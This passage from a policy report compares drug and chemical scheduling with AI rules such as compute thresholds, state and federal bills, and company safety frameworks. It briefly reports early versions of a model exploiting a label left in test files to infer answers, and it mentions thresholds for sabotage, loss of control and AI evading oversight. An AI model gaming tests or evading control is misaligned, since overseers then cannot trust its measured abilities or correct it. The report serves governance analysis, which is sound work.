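All five approaches bring drugs under control, but none offers a quick way to remove or loosen those controls. Cannabis has been in Schedule I since 1970. The health department recommended moving it to Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024. President Trump backed the move in a December 2025 executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

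Much of the dispute is about the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which the Act doesn't define. DEA's older test had five parts, including well-controlled studies showing that the drug works, and was close to the standard for approving a new medicine. In 2023 the health department used a two-part test, which asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of the medical use and whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one such use. At a hearing in June 2026, an FDA official accepted that cannabis would have failed the older test, according to The Drug Report. Kreit (2026) argues that the history of the drug laws undermines DEA's strict reading, and that the health department's findings could even support a less strict schedule than III. The evidence about cannabis is much the same under either test, so its tier depends largely on which one officials apply.

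In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III without the usual procedure, using a power in the Controlled Substances Act that applies when a treaty requires control of a drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that Schedule III now covers cannabis in FDA-approved medicines and cannabis under a state medical licence, while the rest stays in Schedule I. Two identical plants can therefore be in different tiers if only one grower has a licence.

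The change matters most to licensed businesses, which can register with DEA and deduct ordinary expenses on their taxes. By mid-November DEA had registered more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). Recreational sales remain a federal crime, and would be one even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III. The special rules for cannabis research also still apply, although scientists may now buy from state-licensed suppliers.

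The wider proposal is still undecided. A judge began hearing evidence at the end of June and paused the case for two weeks in September after GAO published its audit. *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), from NORML, a group that campaigns for legal cannabis, reports that in October the judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that both sides had filed their last briefs by 6 November and that the judge had not yet made a recommendation. By then more than three years had passed since the health department gave its advice. DEA had taken less than eight weeks to put the three kratom-related substances in the same schedule as most cannabis.

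## Which AI models do current laws and bills single out?

To decide which AI models to cover, lawmakers mostly start from the amount of compute used to train them. The European Union's main threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's is ten times higher. Starting from a number mostly avoids the kind of dispute that drug officials have had for years over phrases such as "accepted medical use". American lawmakers also vary the duties by company size, which the chemical and pathogen lists don't do.

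Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of California's.

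### The European Union's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The figure is only a guide. A model that just plays chess or forecasts the weather does not count as general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that figure, because its range of tasks is narrow. Companies with a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

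The upper tier is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's official online text, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them.

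A company with a model in this tier must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not exempt the company from these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

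A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computers long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before they start. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins, but the model doesn't enter the tier, and the tier's other duties don't apply, until it crosses the threshold.

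Companies that modify somebody else's model usually have none of these duties. The Commission treats them as the new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is enough to put a new model in the upper tier. This rule spares thousands of small firms, but a firm can change a model's behaviour substantially with far less compute.

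### How a company can contest the label

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a company may try to rebut the presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by arguing, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission's guidelines also advise it to describe the model's design, data and training methods. To succeed, its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

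The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the tier. A company can count them towards its duty to reduce risk, but the model stays classified by what it could do without them. Similarly, a laboratory can't get anthrax out of Tier 1 of the select-agent rules by improving its security. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments for leaving the tier. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

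A company's best argument that its model lacks high-impact capabilities may be that other companies' models are now more advanced. The European Commission says the standard of the "most advanced" models will change over time. If the leading models take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, a new model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is above the threshold but used only 4% as much compute, so its maker could plausibly make this argument.

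This keeps the tier small, but it ties the classification to a model's rank instead of its hazard. Sarin would stay in Schedule 1 even if chemists discovered something deadlier. Similarly, a model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear. Its uplift may be smaller by then, but only if the better models will give the same help. If their safeguards prevent that, the older model could remain more useful to an attacker.

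### Annex XIII and the chemical guidelines

When the Commission designates a model individually, it must consider seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. The capability tests can cover how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

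The guidelines for the chemical weapons schedules also list factors for officials to consider without giving weights or a passing score.

| | Chemical weapons guidelines | Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Past use as a weapon | Counts towards Schedules 1 and 3 | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous properties | Toxicity and other properties that suit a weapon | General ability, autonomy and tools, with no particular harm specified |
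| Resources used to make it | Not mentioned | Parameters, data and training compute |
| Wide ordinary use | Counts against a strict tier | Counts towards the strict tier |

The two sets of criteria treat ordinary use in opposite ways. Phosgene stays in the mildest chemical schedule because industry needs it, while an AI model is more likely to enter the EU's upper tier if many people use it. The annex presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The different duties partly explain this contrast. Schedule 1's cap on stocks would ruin an industry that relies on phosgene, but the EU's duties don't limit how many people may use a model, and a fault in a popular model can harm more people.

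Some of the seven criteria in Annex XIII also overlap. Three of them (parameters, data and training compute) mostly measure size, since compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Two more measure how many people or businesses use the model. An official who scored each criterion and added the results would give size and popularity most of the weight without having decided to. The Act doesn't require additive scoring, and the Commission can avoid the problem by relying mainly on capability tests.

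The EU rules improve on the select-agent rules by letting a company ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new and objective reasons. American regulators have published no criteria for moving an agent out of Tier 1. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the upper tier, while protecting trade secrets. The result is a control list of named models, though most are added by formula.

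### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that amount.

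Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its release reports and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

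The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, so the definition includes a simple test of uplift. The law selects which models to cover by compute, and uses this definition only to set what the companies must assess and report.

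New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

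### Earlier American thresholds

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on certain models to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order had two definitions. One described dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction. The other, meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria, covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

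That same month, shortly before the change of president, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence for the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. It exempted open weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

California's legislature had earlier tried two ways to keep a compute threshold from going out of date. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at first covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the training cost more than $100 million.

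This change from "or" to "and" meant that the extra criterion narrowed coverage instead of widening it. Suppose that in 2028 an efficient model matches the 2024 standard after only 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while another takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but costs $60 million because computing has become cheaper. The early version would have covered both models and the final version neither. The change made the rules more likely to miss capable models but less likely to burden companies with modest budgets.

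### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would sort companies that train frontier models into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. The table below gives the cut-offs. Each higher tier would keep the duties of the tiers beneath it, and companies in the top tier would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to continually assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

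The bill also contains an emergency power that doesn't depend on a company's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The power resembles the emergency listing of drugs, except that a drug order lasts two years and the secretary would have to justify an AI order at a hearing if the developer requested one.

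In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unknown how officials would identify these models.

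Both proposals would override state AI laws, though the FRONTIER Act would do so only on subjects such as transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Neither had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the House bill still in committee in September. If a bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

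| Rule and status | What officials measure | Cut-off | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model (in force) | Training compute and type of output | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU systemic risk (in force) | Training compute, or Annex XIII criteria | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or a Commission decision | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
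| California frontier developer (in force) | Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Release reports and incident reports |
| California large frontier developer (in force) | Compute and yearly revenue | As above, and over $500 million | Published safety framework and risk assessments |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Training compute and type of data | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological sequences | Reports to the government |
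| January 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Training compute, closed weights only | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Export licence |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers (bill) | Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Release reports and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large (bill) | Compute, revenue and AI spending over 36 months | As above, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
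| FRONTIER Act, very large (bill) | The same | As above, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing independent verification |
| Senate draft (under negotiation in September) | Capability | No published figure | Duty of care; government may block release |

### Should duties depend on the size of the company?

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not on start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An audit that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a small one out of business, so the burden of control (B) in the earlier threshold formula is relatively larger for the small company.

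Safety is also an argument for regulating companies as well as models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that risk arises from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and the way a company is run, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Testing one model wouldn't reveal that the company guards its weights badly. Their argument supports examining the whole company, but it doesn't show that revenue is the right way to choose which companies to examine.

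Revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned $40 million in 36 months would be in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. California's test would also leave it out of the upper tier. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions of people use. By contrast, a small laboratory that keeps anthrax has the same Tier 1 duties as a large one.

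California's legislature acknowledged this weakness in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. Few small companies can afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but the weakness will matter more as training gets cheaper.

### The case for counting compute

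*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, makes the fullest case for using training compute to decide which models to regulate. Models trained with more compute generally make fewer errors and can do more. A company can estimate the total before training starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Training an advanced model takes specialised chips and costs millions of dollars, so it is hard to do unnoticed. A high threshold also does not affect universities and small firms.

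The European Commission chose compute for similar reasons. It couldn't list precisely everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, and it wanted a criterion that companies could check easily. It still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability. Capability tests measure something closer to the hazard, but developers can run most of them only after training, when somebody could already steal the model.

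The measure is inexact because governments don't agree on what to include. The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, while California's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to generate data and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a model on it. The European method gives a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If California counts only the training, the total is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the state's threshold.

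### What a compute threshold misses

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that first needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only 10<sup>25</sup> about two and a half years later. A model trained with that amount would be far below California's threshold and right at the European one.

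Meanwhile, leading developers have kept using more training compute. The article reports that it grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, or tenfold about every year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it misses efficient models that can do what once caused concern. Raising the threshold, as the United States did for computers, would correct the first error but make the second worse.

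Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can add a lot of ability after the main training run for relatively little compute. California and the EU count these operations in the total but give each one the same weight as an operation in the main run, even if it adds far more ability. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. No training total includes this extra computing, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in what they can do for a user with a large computing budget.

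Ability also doesn't always rise smoothly with compute. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer makes gradual progress look sudden. Either way, the jumps appear at different amounts of compute for different tasks, so no single amount marks the point at which models become dangerous.

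The widest gap is in the coverage of narrow models. The 2023 order set a compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. California's law and the FRONTIER Act have no similar provision and apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for many kinds of task. The EU's upper tier also covers only general-purpose models, although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input. A specialised model for designing toxins could therefore fall outside all three, however much compute was used to train it.

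Companies could also stop just short of a threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips. A developer planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could stop at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the model would probably lose little ability. The incentive is weaker than for chips, because crossing California's line brings mostly reporting duties instead of the loss of a market. The incentive would grow if a government attached something like the Senate's power to block a release to the same threshold.

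Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections, but reply that the number should only be a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and that regulators should update it. The IAEA uses its radioactivity ratio in much the same way. Several AI companies already set their own capability thresholds for the closer examination.

The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since further tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, because the filter excludes them from testing. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a general-purpose model at any level of compute, though someone has to notice the model first. California's law includes no such power, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever tests reveal.

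## How do AI companies assign models to risk levels?

Current laws use training compute to select the companies that must assess their most advanced models, but mostly let those companies decide which abilities are dangerous. The companies set capability thresholds, which describe levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and publish them in documents usually called safety frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary policies but now have some legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

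### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains, with two levels in each. A model has High capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Each domain has its own version of the test:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
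| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |
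| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer | Fully automates AI research |

"Hardened" systems are those with strong protections against attack. OpenAI still used both levels in September 2026, though it had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the framework would change.

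Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability, the top tier, also needs them during development (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls and, for public release, protections against misuse. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating, which makes it hard to judge whether the Critical threshold is in the right place.

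### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for one set of protections. The current policy has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Test | Anthropic's planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3: filters on requests and answers, searches for weaknesses, security controls |
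| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough trust, access and independence that sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible | Regular public reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
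| Automated research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, outside review |

Some of these tests are more precise than they look. "Competitive cost" means within a factor of five, and a doubled pace means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their methods each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would produce an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain.

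The thresholds also cover different risks from OpenAI's. None of the four is for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI has given its highest rating. The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a model, so a model could cross it without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access and relied on it more.

Anthropic's duties at the highest risk levels now depend partly on what other companies are doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. If a model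 crosses the research threshold and Anthropic lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, the company still commits to delaying the model, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one.

### Google DeepMind and the European tiers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also deals with models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews the model's safeguards and strengthens security for its weights. The company also sets alert thresholds for its tests, so that a model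 triggers a warning before it reaches a level.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, brings these separate schemes closer together. Its safety chapter (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of the kinds Google DeepMind lists, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin when it applies the tiers.

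The Code lets companies write their own tiers, so two signatories can put similar models in different ones. But the Code does affect which domains the tiers cover. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, has tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code also requires a tier that the company's model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest level has to describe another one above it. The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical.

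### How OpenAI classified Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and found large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Its earlier models had reached only High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

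OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one. The company therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

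OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, but no advice. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside laboratory, reported a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

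OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems but doesn't specify how many, or how hardened they must be. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which was reasonable given its own experts' results, but another company could apply the same definition to the same evidence and use Irregular's results to justify a High rating instead of Critical.

The Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release but stopped neither. States may not use a Schedule 1 chemical in industry, whereas OpenAI may sell a Critical model once its leaders decide that the safeguards are sufficient. For Astra, they made that decision with advice from an internal safety group.

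### When a company can't rule the threshold out

OpenAI tightened controls on Astra before reaching a final answer on cybersecurity. From 7 August, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights, monitored all its work as an agent and paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new standards. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. In effect, OpenAI provisionally placed the model in the top tier for 25 days, much as American officials can control a drug before evaluating it.

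Astra's classification in biology is still provisional. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, based on four tests of whether it can solve practical laboratory problems. OpenAI set most of the pass marks at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
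| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passes three of the four tests with this adjustment and two without it. The adjustment makes sense for a safety test, but it can make a model trained to refuse more questions appear more capable. OpenAI gives no rule for how many tests a model must pass to be rated High, and says that studies of people working in laboratories may eventually change the conclusion.

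Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical capability in biology, three of which were new. It came closest on a test of predicting how changes to a harmless virus affect its assembly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds partly on expert advice and said three were difficult to set.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of its threshold for AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had made such caution a rule, letting a model keep the lower level of safeguards only if its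 abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

If a company adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the test score at which it acts depends on how accurate its tests are. Suppose a company could score dangerous ability on a single scale with a threshold of 100, and its tests were accurate to within 20 points. If it added safeguards only when it was sure a model had crossed the threshold, it would act at a score of 120. If it added them whenever it couldn't rule that out, it would act at 80. Tests accurate to within 5 points would raise the second score to 95, though the framework's threshold would still be 100.

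The lower line is easier to defend when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. It also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, because inconclusive results will lead it to put safeguards on harmless models. But the company decides for itself how much doubt is enough. Nobody can completely rule out any ability, so "cannot rule out" means that the remaining chance is too high, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for what is too high.

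### Access for trusted users

The companies soften the effect of a high rating by giving some users functions they withhold from the public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited group of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access, and that paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses more cybersecurity requests. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a service called Daybreak Blue. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

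Anthropic likewise exempts some trusted users from its filters for dangerous chemistry and biology. In 2024 it planned to judge applicants on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their work would be. Workers who handle select agents are also vetted as individuals.

Trusted access reduces the burden on legitimate use without moving a model to a lower tier, but it can't remove that burden entirely. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Checking users also creates a new weakness, because an attacker can take over a trusted account, a danger OpenAI included in its planning for Astra. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reserve some of its functions for people it has checked.

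### Why the thresholds have so few numbers

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that many of the gaps were technically avoidable.

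Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them, and many allowed the company to choose its response "as appropriate". The researchers wanted companies to state the probability and severity of harm they would tolerate. Companies would then use these limits to derive a test score that triggers safeguards and a standard that the safeguards must meet, and outsiders could check each step.

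The low scores may not reflect what companies do, because the study assessed written commitments. It also came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The researchers work at SaferAI, which also helped develop the model framework behind the criteria. A company that disagreed with that framework would score badly even if its own approach worked. But the finding about undefined words is easy to confirm. For example, OpenAI refers to "many" hardened systems without defining "many".

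In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat how to set risk criteria and when to accept risk as unsettled questions. They sort problems by whether they persist because scientists disagree, because AI companies depart from established risk management, or because companies don't carry out a practice everyone agrees on. This distinction matters for vague thresholds because more research could show which test scores predict real harm, but it can't settle how much harm is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also note that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect, so a threshold for the model alone can miss what a complete system can do.

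Anthropic says it avoids numbers because AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It accepts that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

OpenAI's experience supports part of this case. By the time it assessed Astra, it had retired both automated tests it had used to identify High capability in cybersecurity, because models had become too good for the tests to distinguish between them. It was also retiring two biology tests. In one, early versions of Astra had worked out from a label left in the test files that each question had a single correct answer. A framework that named these tests and their pass marks would have gone out of date within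 a couple of years. That is a reason not to fix test scores in a framework, but a company could still publish the largest chance of a mass-casualty event it is willing to accept, since that number doesn't depend on any particular benchmark.

### Compared with what?

Many of the thresholds depend on uplift, so a company has to choose what to compare its model with. For new types of weapon, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Other companies may compare a model with whatever is available today, including their competitors' models. Risk measured this way is called marginal risk.

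The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project with books and the internet, 4% with the models of 2023 and 11% with a competitor's current model. A new model raises the chance to 13%. Its uplift is 11 percentage points over books and the internet, nine over the models of 2023 and two over the competitor's model. If the threshold were five points, the new model would cross it on the first two comparisons but not on the third.

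There is a sound argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding the model burdens its users and prevents little harm. American officials kept raising their limits on computer exports for this reason. But if the baseline rises with each release, small increases can add up to a large one. If five companies in turn each raise the chance of success by two percentage points, the total increase is ten points, yet none of them crosses the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

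Companies can also use competitors' behaviour to decide on safeguards after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Anthropic allows arguments from marginal risk, with conditions. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. It also promises to acknowledge when the total risk is high, even if its own contribution is small. These conditions make the company's reasoning easier to examine, but they don't limit how far the baseline risk can rise.

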